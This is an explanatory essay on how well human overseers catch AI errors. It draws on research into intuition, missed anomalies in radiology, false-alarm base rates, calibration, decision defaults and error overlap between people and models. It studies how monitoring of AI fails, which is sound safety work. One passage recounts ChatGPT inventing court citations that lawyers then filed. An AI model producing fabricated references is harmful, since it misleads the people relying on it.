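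Only 2 of 46 gut feelings in this group were right, or about 4%. That is still much higher than 0.2%, and a second look at 46 children seems worthwhile if it catches two cases of something like meningitis. But with only two successes, the estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82. The feeling may also have influenced the outcome, because the study counted an infection as serious if it led to hospital admission, and a worried doctor is more likely to send a child to hospital. The typhoid physician also helped make the predictions come true, and both cases show why a judge's actions should not help determine whether she was right.

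Two later studies were less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 practices in England. Doctors who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling wasn't associated with children coming back. The feeling may still have been useful. Fast breathing, pallor and other signs contributed to it, so an analysis that adjusts for those signs measures only what the feeling adds to them. The extra treatment may also have prevented some children from getting worse.

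*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* studied children with fever and found that a clinician's feeling that a child was seriously ill had limited predictive value, especially when it came from trainee paediatricians rather than their senior colleagues. But feeling reassured that the illness would pass by itself did predict the absence of serious bacterial infection. This fits the idea that clinicians are good at recognising the normal, though it also means that failing to recognise a case as normal is a weaker sign of serious illness than the Flemish figures suggest.

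### Missing what is in plain view

Experts can also miss large anomalies while looking straight at them. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty radiologists didn't see it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. None of 25 people without medical training saw the gorilla, so expertise may have helped slightly, but the samples are too small to be sure.

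A radiologist could reasonably ignore a gorilla on a scan because it has nothing to do with medicine. In 2021 Lauren Williams and colleagues, including Drew, repeated the test with a medically important abnormality. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Two-thirds of the radiologists missed the mass, and experience didn't predict who would. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it.

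These radiologists knew what normal lungs and breasts look like, so knowing what is normal isn't enough to make people notice an anomaly. Klein's lieutenant had the advantage that the anomaly interfered with his task, because the fire he was trying to put out wouldn't go out. The breast mass didn't interfere with the search for nodules. Similarly, an overseer who has to confirm the labels on vehicles might not see the people standing next to them. The result with the broader instructions suggests that organisations can reduce such failures by changing what they ask people to look for, although a broad search probably takes longer.

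Rare targets are hard to find even when people are looking for them, a problem known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that many of these errors were slips of the hand, because people who keep pressing the "absent" key start to press it too quickly. In their simpler search task, allowing people to correct their last answer removed most of the effect. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that the effect persisted in searches of luggage images even when people could correct themselves.

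Radiologists also seem to miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the session was a test and may have tried harder, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The finding matters for human oversight of AI because, as a system improves, its overseer sees fewer errors and may miss a larger share of those that remain.

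### How often an alarm is right

Even an observant overseer will raise mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose she notices 80% of anomalies and wrongly suspects 5% of normal cases. If a proportion $p$ of cases are anomalies, the chance that one of her alarms is right is

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.05(1-p)}$$

For 100,000 cases, the numbers are:

| | Anomalies are 1 in 1,000 | Anomalies are 1 in 20 |
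|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Anomalies she notices | 80 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.6% | 46% |

Her skill is the same in both columns. The value of an alarm that is right 1.6% of the time depends on how much effort it takes to check. Re-examining a child takes little effort, but at 5,000 targets a day, the rate reported for Maven, she would raise about 250 false alarms to catch four anomalies. Her colleagues would probably stop taking her seriously, and she might begin to doubt herself. Klein and colleagues note that people come to dismiss the symptoms of real trouble when false alarms are frequent.

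An overseer could raise fewer false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but she would then miss more anomalies. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse this trade-off, assumes that normal and anomalous cases produce overlapping amounts of suspicion and that an observer raises the alarm when suspicion passes a threshold. If both amounts follow normal distributions with equal spread, an overseer who cuts her false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of normal cases will notice only 46% of anomalies instead of 80%. Even then, if 1 in 1,000 cases is anomalous, only about 8.5% of her alarms will be right. The low-prevalence effect may partly be a reasonable response to this problem, since people who rarely find anything learn to demand more evidence and so miss more.

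Distribution shift can make AI failures much more common. If the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, each of the overseer's alarms is far more likely to be right, but she may not know that the rate has changed. She could find out by counting her alarms, since she would raise about 51 per 1,000 cases at the lower rate and 88 at the higher one. A sustained rise in alarms is therefore better evidence of a shift than any single alarm, provided that someone records them and her threshold for raising them stays the same.

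### AI errors that look normal

The assumption that an overseer notices 80% of anomalies is far too generous for some AI errors, because an output seems anomalous only if it conflicts with her expectations. Anyone would question a detector that reported a submarine in the desert. She may notice that it has labeled a truck as a tank if the image is clear. But if it labels an ally's tank as hostile because the enemy uses the same type of tank, the label won't conflict with her expectations unless she knows that allied units are nearby.

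An opponent can create the same situation on purpose. Klein and colleagues describe a naval exercise in which the crew of a US cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six approached, the commander took them for the lead group, since large raids often arrive in smaller flights, and sent fighters to intercept them. The main raid of more than 30 aircraft then came from another direction, and the cruiser detected it too late to stop it at a safe distance. The six aircraft worked as a decoy because they looked like the start of the raid the commander expected.

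An AI system can also fail by producing no output. If a detector overlooks a tank, nothing appears on the screen for the overseer to question, so she has to notice that something is missing. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his defences, then noticed that no other ship was reporting the missile, although all the ships in the area should have detected it. He correctly concluded that the report was probably false. He could infer this because the other ships had their own radars. If they had all been relaying information from one sensor, he would have learned nothing new from their silence.

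Text from language models can be wrong without seeming odd, even to professionals. In 2023 lawyers in a suit against the airline Avianca filed a brief in a New York court citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The names and citations looked like those of real cases. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the decisions. They could do this without a better sense of what a citation looks like because they had a source of information that didn't depend on ChatGPT.

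Research on older forms of automation suggests that reviewing a machine's proposals is a bad way to find its errors. In a 1994 study by Charles Layton and colleagues, people planning flights missed flaws in plans that a computer recommended. In 2001 Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter had airline pilots accept or reject an automated system's recommendations in simulated flights. The pilots often failed to notice that a recommendation conflicted with safe operation, because they couldn't anticipate how it would affect the aircraft's later configuration and so had no clear expectation for it to violate.

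Klein and colleagues predict that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will detect early signs of trouble more slowly than people who have to form their own. If so, reversing the roles would help. In a 1999 study by Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues, people did the analysis themselves while the computer supplied reminders and criticism, and this helped them with cases that were difficult for either the person or the machine alone. But the person then has to do much of the work that automation was supposed to save, so this arrangement suits a difficult diagnosis better than a queue of thousands of targets.

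## From noticing an anomaly to acting on it

An overseer who notices that something is wrong still has to decide what to do. She may have to assess how far to trust her own judgment, work out what is happening, or choose an action that is safe whatever the explanation. These are separate abilities, and someone who can choose a safe action may manage without the other two.

### Confidence and its sources

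An expert senses that a case is atypical by comparing it with others she has seen, and she gets better at this with experience. But to judge whether her hunch is sound, she would have to know where it came from. Kahneman and Klein think that experts can detect broken patterns in the world but have no comparable skill at detecting patterns in their own thinking.

People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so redundant and flimsy evidence makes them overconfident. An analyst who sees a label, a high score and a neat box around a vehicle may think the three support each other, although one AI system produced them all.

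People also fail to check answers that feel right. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. About half the students at top American universities answer 10 cents, as do up to 90% at less selective ones, although nearly all of them could do the addition that shows this is wrong.

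Kahneman and Klein repeat a common saying that true experts know when they don't know, and add that non-experts certainly don't. The saying is hard to refute, because we can always decide afterwards that someone who failed to recognise her limits wasn't a true expert. It also offers little reassurance if expertise is fractionated, so that a person who is an expert at one task may be a non-expert at the next. She could lose the ability to recognise her limits when she moves from one to the other.

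### Calibration in forecasters and physicians

Calibration studies provide a better test, because they compare people's stated confidence with what happens. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains 30% of the times she gives a 30% chance of rain. American forecasters have published such probabilities nationwide since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that these forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

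An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests how narrow this ability can be. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for point and area probabilities, among others. A point probability is the chance of rain at a particular place, and forecasters published an average of these every day. An area probability is the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which the experiment defined as rain at one or more of 20 gauges. It was not part of the official forecast. In 771 sets of forecasts made over one winter, the point probabilities were reliable, but the area probabilities were on average considerably too low.

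The two are related. If $\theta_i$ is 1 when it rains at gauge $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$p_i = P(\theta_i = 1), \qquad a = P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{20}\theta_i \ge 1\Big) \ge \max_i p_i$$

The area probability $a$ can't be lower than any of the point probabilities $p_i$, but how much higher it is depends on how scattered the rain is. If four gauges each have a 20% chance of rain, the chance of rain at one or more of them is 20% if rain always falls on all four together, 59% if rain at each gauge is independent of the others, and 80% if it never falls on two at once.

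Limited feedback may explain why forecasters did worse on area probabilities. They normally checked their forecasts against a single official gauge, which showed whether it had rained there but not elsewhere in the city. The area question may also be harder, since it requires judging how scattered the rain will be. Confusion over definitions is a less likely explanation, because the researchers printed the definitions on the response sheets. Whatever the reason, the forecasters' good calibration did not extend to a slightly different question about the same rain.

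Physicians often get worse feedback than forecasters. In a study published in 1981 by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with coughs, and X-rays then showed who had it. Pneumonia was much rarer than the physicians' estimates implied. In ordinary practice, a physician who suspects pneumonia may prescribe antibiotics and see the patient recover, though the patient would often have recovered without them. The physicians may also have given high estimates to be safe, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating a cold.

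Physicians' confidence also seems to change too little with the difficulty of a case. In 2013 Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians were right about 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. These physicians would have been poor judges of when to ask for help. But four written cases are a small sample, and a hard case isn't always an unfamiliar one.

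Good calibration on average can hide this problem. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure of every judgment. She is right 93% of the time on familiar cases and 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and 95% of cases are familiar. Overall she is right about 90% of the time, so she appears perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is far too high in the unfamiliar cases, where people most rely on her. She lacks what forecasters call resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* reports that even the American rain forecasts, though relatively well calibrated, were somewhat lacking in resolution.

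We therefore have little reason to expect calibration to hold on unfamiliar cases. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning it, rather than at her confidence. An overseer can ask herself whether she has judged similar cases before and found out how they ended, and her organisation can check its records. Some professionals already seem to think this way. Kahneman and Klein say that engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their field, and that people learn such limits where methods are standard, feedback is clear and errors have direct consequences. The St. Louis forecasters might also have declined to publish area probabilities, but the researchers had asked for them.

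### Three levels of control

In an interview that Becker's Hospital Review's *Should executives trust their guts?* quotes, Klein advises people to treat a gut feeling as "an important data point" and then evaluate it deliberately. This evaluation is a different kind of mental work from the recognition that produced the feeling. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control what they do. As Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, describes them, they are:

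- Skill-based behaviour consists of smooth, practised movements that need no conscious control, such as riding a bicycle.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule or procedure to a situation that the person recognises. She may have learned the rule from experience or from a manual.
- Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person states her goal, forms a plan and uses a mental model of how things work to predict what the plan would do.

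A person has to notice that no rule she knows fits the situation before she moves to knowledge-based behaviour, and even then she may keep looking for another rule. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. One gauge showed a high water level, so the operators thought the system contained too much water. One of them later told Congress that he had interpreted the gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents that the plant's designers had anticipated. Another said that they were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although no one had written a procedure that fit the accident.

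Rasmussen's laboratory reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not, or could not have, anticipated. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) use this finding to distinguish events that are unfamiliar only to operators from those that are also unfamiliar to designers. Operators can use a procedure or an automatic control for events that designers foresaw, but they have to improvise when designers did not foresee the event.

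Improvising is slow and laborious because people have to reason one step at a time. They can hold only a little information in working memory as they do this, so they easily lose track of a step or forget a possibility. Experts normally have less to keep in mind because they group details into familiar patterns, as chess masters do. In an unfamiliar situation, they presumably have fewer patterns to use and must remember more details separately.

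Analysis can also produce much larger errors than perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave people a size-judgment task in two forms, one done by eye and one by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer with arithmetic, but the spread of answers was more than ten times as large. An overseer who abandons her first impression for a calculation may therefore replace a small error with a much larger one. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising from such results, and recognition can fail when a situation matches nothing in the overseer's experience, but asking her to stop and think doesn't guarantee a better answer.

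Designers can make the reasoning easier by displaying the right information. Some relations always hold in a working plant, such as that the water flowing into a tank minus the water flowing out equals the change in the amount stored. A leak breaks this relation, so an operator can discover it, even if nobody foresaw it, when she sees all three quantities but not when she sees only the water level. After discovering a fault, she can narrow the search by asking which function has failed and examining only the parts that serve it, as someone repairing a television might trace a fault to the power supply before looking at individual components.

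This kind of help is harder to give to the overseer of a neural network. She may know enough about tanks and roads to question a label, but engineers can rarely give her a short list of relations that hold among the network's internal numbers whenever it is working properly.

### Critiquing and correcting a first impression

Recognition and analysis can work together. *Metarecognition in time-stressed decision making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) describes a recognition/metacognition model in which recognition supplies an initial assessment and the person then looks for flaws in it. The assessment may be incomplete, conflict with some of the evidence, or depend on an unreliable assumption. The person can correct it by collecting information, searching their memory for relevant knowledge, or changing an assumption to see what follows.

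*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) illustrates the process with a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on radar at close range, flew towards the ship, ignored a radio warning and then began to circle. The officer on watch suspected an attack, but an attacker had no reason to circle in plain view, and this aircraft was emitting no radar signals. He could reconcile both facts with an attack by assuming that the pilot's radar had broken. The captain considered another explanation, that the aircraft was American, had a broken radio, and was making a poor attempt at the triangle that returning aircraft flew to identify themselves. This also required unlikely assumptions, but fewer of them. He accepted it but kept weapons ready in case he was wrong, and the aircraft turned out to be friendly.

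Neither man found an explanation that easily fitted everything. Cohen and colleagues argue that people shouldn't drop an assessment because of one piece of conflicting evidence, since in a confusing situation even the correct assessment will usually conflict with some evidence. Instead, people should notice how many special assumptions they need to preserve each explanation, and try another when those assumptions become too strained.

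People also need a way to decide whether to think at all. Cohen and colleagues call theirs the quick test, and advise acting at once unless three conditions hold:

1. The risk of delay is acceptable.
2. An error would be costly.
3. The situation is unusual or problematic.

The third condition depends on how well the situation matches familiar patterns. Experts can judge this fairly well, so the test doesn't rely on how confident they feel. Experienced officers also gained time to think. Junior officers tended to stop deliberating as soon as an aircraft came within the range listed for its weapons. Senior officers asked at what range this enemy had actually fired in the past and what the pilot would have to do before firing, and they planned responses they could start quickly.

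### Training officers to question an assessment

Cohen and colleagues turned these methods into a short course. In one exercise, an instructor tells officers that, according to an infallible crystal ball, their conclusion is false, and they have to explain how the evidence could still be true. The instructor then rules out each explanation they give, and they have to find another. The exercise might have helped the Israeli general who failed to imagine an innocent reason for an airliner's behaviour, but it can produce only explanations that someone in the room can think of.

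The researchers tested the course twice in simulated naval scenarios. In the first study, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others attended unrelated lectures and discussions. In the second, 35 officers with less relevant experience had two longer sessions, and the researchers compared their answers before and after the training.

| Average result | First study: untrained and trained officers | Second study: before and after training |
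|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence identified | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Explanations of conflicting evidence | 0.4 and 0.7 (could be chance) | 2.6 and 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments suggested | 3.3 and 3.6 (could be chance) | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, in one scenario | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% |
| Agreement with an expert, in the other scenario | No change | No change |

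The course clearly taught officers to produce more objections and alternatives, but it is less certain that it made them more accurate. Accuracy improved in only one scenario of each study, and it was measured against the opinion of one retired officer, who had designed the scenarios. The second study had no untrained group, so practice with the simulator may explain some of its gains. Officers' confidence did not fall in either study and may have risen slightly, which is reassuring only if their judgments also improved.

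The tests also removed two of the main difficulties of oversight. The researchers paused the scenario while officers wrote their answers, so the officers could think without events moving on. The researchers also asked for conflicting evidence and alternatives, so officers didn't have to realise that a case needed them. Even the crystal ball exercise takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for one ambiguous aircraft but impossible for every item in a fast queue. An overseer there would need to pick out the few cases that deserve it.

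### Acting without an explanation

Sometimes a person can act well without finishing the analysis. Klein's fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of the house before he knew there was a basement. He did not need to identify the problem first, because leaving would protect the crew from almost anything that might be wrong with the building.

Delaying can work too, especially if the person uses the time to get information. Cohen and colleagues describe an aircraft that approached a US cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. Everything except its slow speed suggested an attack. The officer in charge of air defence tried four explanations for the speed, and none was convincing. He held off and warned the aircraft by pointing the ship's fire control radar at it. He still couldn't explain the speed, but the warning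 was likely to make the pilot identify the aircraft, and the pilot immediately identified it as friendly.

Referring a case to someone else is useful if that person knows more and can answer in time. The fire chiefs who faced a burning oil tank could wait for consultants because the fire was likely to burn for days. An organisation that relies on referral shouldn't count on people to refer cases when they feel doubtful, since the physicians' confidence fell so little on hard cases. It can require a second opinion whenever a case has certain observable features, such as a location or type of sensor that the overseer hasn't dealt with before.

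But waiting can kill people. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. A year later the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. Always holding fire would have saved the airliner but not the Stark. In combat, the value of withholding fire depends on who bears the risk.

Two hypothetical medical cases show how much the available default matters. A pharmacist and a stroke doctor each oversee an AI system, and each notices something odd without knowing what it means. The pharmacist's system has approved a repeat prescription for a patient who still has a week's supply of tablets, so she can hold it overnight and call his doctor. The stroke doctor's system has interpreted a brain scan as showing a clot and recommends a drug to dissolve it. Her patient will lose brain tissue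 while she hesitates if the system is right, but the drug may kill him if he is bleeding instead.

Let $p$ be the chance that the system is wrong, $L$ the harm from following a wrong recommendation and $M$ the harm from holding back a right one. Holding back does less harm on average if

$$pL > (1-p)M, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{M}{L+M}$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 in both cases, while $M$ is 1 for the prescription and 60 for the stroke drug. The pharmacist should hold the prescription if the chance of an error is above about 1%, but the stroke doctor should withhold the drug only if that chance is above 37.5%.

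An observant overseer's alarms, in the example used earlier, were right 1.6% of the time when anomalies were rare and 46% when they were common. If the system is wrong in every anomalous case and right in every other, the expected harm is:

| Chance that the system is wrong | Fill the prescription | Hold it | Give the stroke drug | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 59.0 |
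| 46% | 46.0 | 0.5 | 46.0 | 32.4 |

The pharmacist should hold the prescription in both situations, so her suspicion is useful even if she never learns what caused it. The stroke doctor should give the drug in one situation and withhold it in the other, and her feeling that something is odd doesn't tell her which situation she is in. Within minutes, she needs a diagnosis or at least some idea of how often the system is currently failing.

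Holding a prescription, the pharmacist's default, can also do harm. If holding a correct prescription did twice as much harm, and only 1.6% of her alarms were right, she would do better to fill the prescriptions that alarm her. The number of holds also matters, because a doctor who can take one call from a pharmacist may not be able to take 50.

Organisations can sometimes create a safer default in advance. The hospital could keep a second specialist on call to look at the scan while a nurse prepares the drug, so that checking takes much less time. This reduces $M$ in the formula and lets the stroke doctor act on weaker suspicions. Setting this up may also be easier than teaching her to diagnose failures that nobody has seen yet.

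However, someone has to choose the default before the unfamiliar case arrives, and may choose one suited to the wrong kind of emergency. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling. The operators had learned, as a precaution, not to let one part of the system fill completely with water, so they cut back the emergency water supply. Cutting it back was sensible if the system held too much water but disastrous if the system was leaking. Unlike the lieutenant's order to leave the house, their precaution was safe only if they understood what was wrong.

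## Whether people and AI fail on the same cases

When no safe default is available, an overseer has to be right on the cases that the AI gets wrong. Researchers can check for this by giving a person and an AI the same cases and recording which ones each gets wrong. This can't show whether the person would do better than the AI in exactly the same situation, because the two are never in quite the same situation. A radiologist, for example, has examined patients for years, while a program that reads scans has learned only from labelled images.

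### Four kinds of case

A case can be familiar or unfamiliar to the AI, and familiar or unfamiliar to the person. For a hospital that uses AI to read chest X-rays, the four combinations might be:

| | Familiar to the radiologist | Unfamiliar to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the AI | Ordinary pneumonia, on the hospital's usual scanner | A rare lung disease that she has never met, although the training data included hundreds of examples from elsewhere |
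| Unfamiliar to the AI | Pneumonia on a new portable scanner with less contrast, a model she used in her last job | The first patients with a new disease, as in early 2020 |

The new scanner is unfamiliar only to the AI, just as snow was unfamiliar only to Maven's detector. With the rare disease, the radiologist may do harm, because she could reject a correct answer from the AI as odd. With the new disease, she may still do better than the AI if she has information the AI lacks, such as that the patient has just returned from a city with an outbreak.

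Situations can be more or less familiar, and familiarity doesn't determine whether a person or an AI is right. Boult's CartPole program kept working well under many conditions that its assumptions didn't cover, and experts also make mistakes on familiar cases.

To be useful, the radiologist only has to be more accurate than the AI on the cases she takes over. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of all X-rays and she is right on 85%. On images from the new scanner, which make up 2% of the total, the AI is right 40% of the time and she is right 80%. If she reads only those images, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 95.8%. If she reads everything, it falls to 85%. She is less accurate on the new images than on average, but she still helps because the AI's accuracy drops much more.

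This arrangement works because the hospital knows which scanner produced each image. When nothing marks the unfamiliar cases, somebody has to find them first.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a person and an AI system each get 80 out of 100 cases right. Her value as a check depends on how many of the AI's 20 errors she shares:

| Cases both get wrong | AI errors on which she is right | Error consistency |
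|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | −0.25 |

Error correlation is the degree to which a person and an AI system err on the same cases. For answers that are simply right or wrong, a common measure is error consistency, which Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed in 2020. It compares how often the two are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If the person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_A$, then

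$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_H p_A + (1-p_H)(1-p_A), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which they really are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. In the example, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they share 12 errors, each is alone in getting 8 cases wrong, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $\kappa$ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Negative values mean that they share fewer errors than chance would produce. The lowest possible value is −1, but only for judges who are wrong half the time, because more accurate judges agree on many correct answers.

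For numerical judgments, such as the probability of an election result, researchers can correlate the person's errors with the AI's. A positive correlation means that the two tend to err in the same direction, too high or too low, on the same questions.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) also measures misclassification agreement, which is how often two judges choose the same category when both are wrong, because error consistency doesn't show whether their wrong answers match. If an AI labels a truck as a tank and an analyst thinks it is a bus, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again, but she has no such reason if she also thinks it is a tank.

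A mixture of easy and hard cases can also produce a positive error consistency. Suppose both judges are always right on the easy half of the cases, and each is right half the time on the hard half, independently of the other. Their errors are unrelated within each half, but $\kappa$ over all the cases is 0.33. This overlap still matters if one judge is an AI and the other is its overseer. The AI's errors all occur on hard cases, so the overseer is right on only 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong, compared with 75% of all cases. Her average accuracy therefore overstates how often she can correct the AI.

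### Why errors overlap

Some changes in the input affect an AI system much more than a person. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise objects in images with one type of visual noise. The networks became better than people at images with that noise but did very badly with other types, even one that looks much the same to people. A new sensor can have a similar effect. In such cases the person and the AI should share few errors, so the person is a good check on the AI.

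Neither people nor AI have relevant experience with a new weapon or a new disease. Both may mistake it for the most similar thing they know, and they may well choose the same thing. For example, chest scans from the first patients with an unknown lung infection could look like ordinary pneumonia to both a radiologist and software trained on ordinary pneumonia.

Errors can also overlap because the AI learned from people. If the analysts who label training images regularly mistake inflatable decoys for tanks, a detector trained on their labels will learn the same mistake. Engineers who test the detector against similar labels will count the mistake as a correct answer, so the detector will appear accurate. Language models learn mostly from human writing and may inherit its gaps. If medical textbooks describe a rash only as it looks on pale skin, doctors and language models that learned from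 them may both fail to recognise it on dark skin.

An AI's errors on off-distribution cases can overlap a little or a lot with a person's, depending on what has changed and whether both learned from the same sources.

### Distorted photographs

Image recognition provides the most detailed comparisons, because researchers can show the same picture to a person and a model and change it in controlled ways. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise or low contrast. Each person or model chose among 16 categories, such as dog or boat. People had once been clearly better at recognising distorted images, but by then the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets.

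The models still made different errors from the people, and they agreed much more with each other, even when trained by quite different methods. This suggests that a person can be a better check on a model than a second model, even if the second model is more accurate than the person. However, models trained on much larger collections of images often made errors more like people's, so this benefit may be smaller for more capable models.

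Xu and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2026 and asked what off-distribution should mean for a person. Engineers can compare an image with a model's training data, but nobody has a record of everything a person has ever seen. The researchers instead ranked the distortions by how far they reduced human accuracy. For each condition, such as one level of blur, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

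where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average accuracy on distorted and undistorted images, on a logit scale, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. The resulting scores fell into four groups, from images that people recognised about as well as normal ones to images on which they could only guess.

People's errors resembled one another more than they resembled any model's. When the distortions were mild, people often failed on the same images, and for some distortions this agreement rose slightly even as accuracy fell. Several models came close to people in the wrong categories they chose, but differed more from people in which images they got wrong. On moderately difficult images, people often did better than models when blur had removed the fine detail.

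When distortion left people guessing, they no longer agreed much even with each other. Low error consistency between people and AI is therefore weak evidence that their skills are complementary, because a person who guesses at random will also make different errors from the AI. To complement the AI, a person has to be right on a useful share of the cases where it fails.

Ranking images by difficulty is a sensible way to compare different distortions, but difficulty isn't the same as unfamiliarity. Blurred scenes are familiar to anyone who has looked through a wet windscreen, but they are still hard to make out. A commander may also misjudge an unfamiliar building that seems easy to judge because it looks like an ordinary one.

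The models' training data have also changed since 2021. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that many recent models learned from huge collections of web images, which contain blur, noise and compression errors. A test with blurred photographs is no longer off-distribution for those models. The researchers therefore created six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

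The researchers compared 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 19 university students, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. Models did much worse on these images than on the older test, but the best ones still matched or beat the best students. This is evidence against a general human advantage with unfamiliar input, since the students had probably not seen such pictures before either.

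However, the objects were all familiar, so the experiment tested a covariate shift, not a new category or a changed answer. The students also had little time to look at each picture and no way to get more information. An overseer with a full minute and a second camera might do better.

### Skin lesions from new clinics

In a study published in 2019, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues compared 511 doctors and other readers with 139 algorithms at diagnosing pigmented skin lesions from photographs. More than half the readers were board-certified dermatologists. On sets of 30 images, the readers averaged 17.9 correct diagnoses and the algorithms 19.9.

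Some of the images came from sources that were not in the training data. The experts trailed the three best algorithms by 11.4% on images from sources in the training set, but by only 3.6% on images from new sources. This fits the argument for oversight, since a change of clinic and camera seems to have hurt the algorithms more than the experts. But the best algorithms were still more accurate on the new images, so giving those images to an expert instead would, on average, have made diagnoses slightly worse.

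A smaller gap doesn't prove that the algorithms got worse, because the images from new sources might also have been easier for people. It also doesn't show how many of the algorithms' errors the experts would have caught. Consulting both would add little if the experts failed on the same lesions, but a lot if they got most of those lesions right and someone could tell which answer to trust. The readers worked from photographs alone, whereas a dermatologist in a clinic can ask whether a mole has changed.

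### How often people are right when AI is wrong

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a language model question by question. The study used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, reading, factual research and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. Three to five people, from a pool of 420 recruited through the online platform Prolific, also answered each question, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

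The researchers set aside one test that the AI found too easy and used some of the remaining questions to tune their methods. On the other 952, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Together these figures imply roughly the following:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41% | 28% |
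| AI wrong | 9% | 22% |

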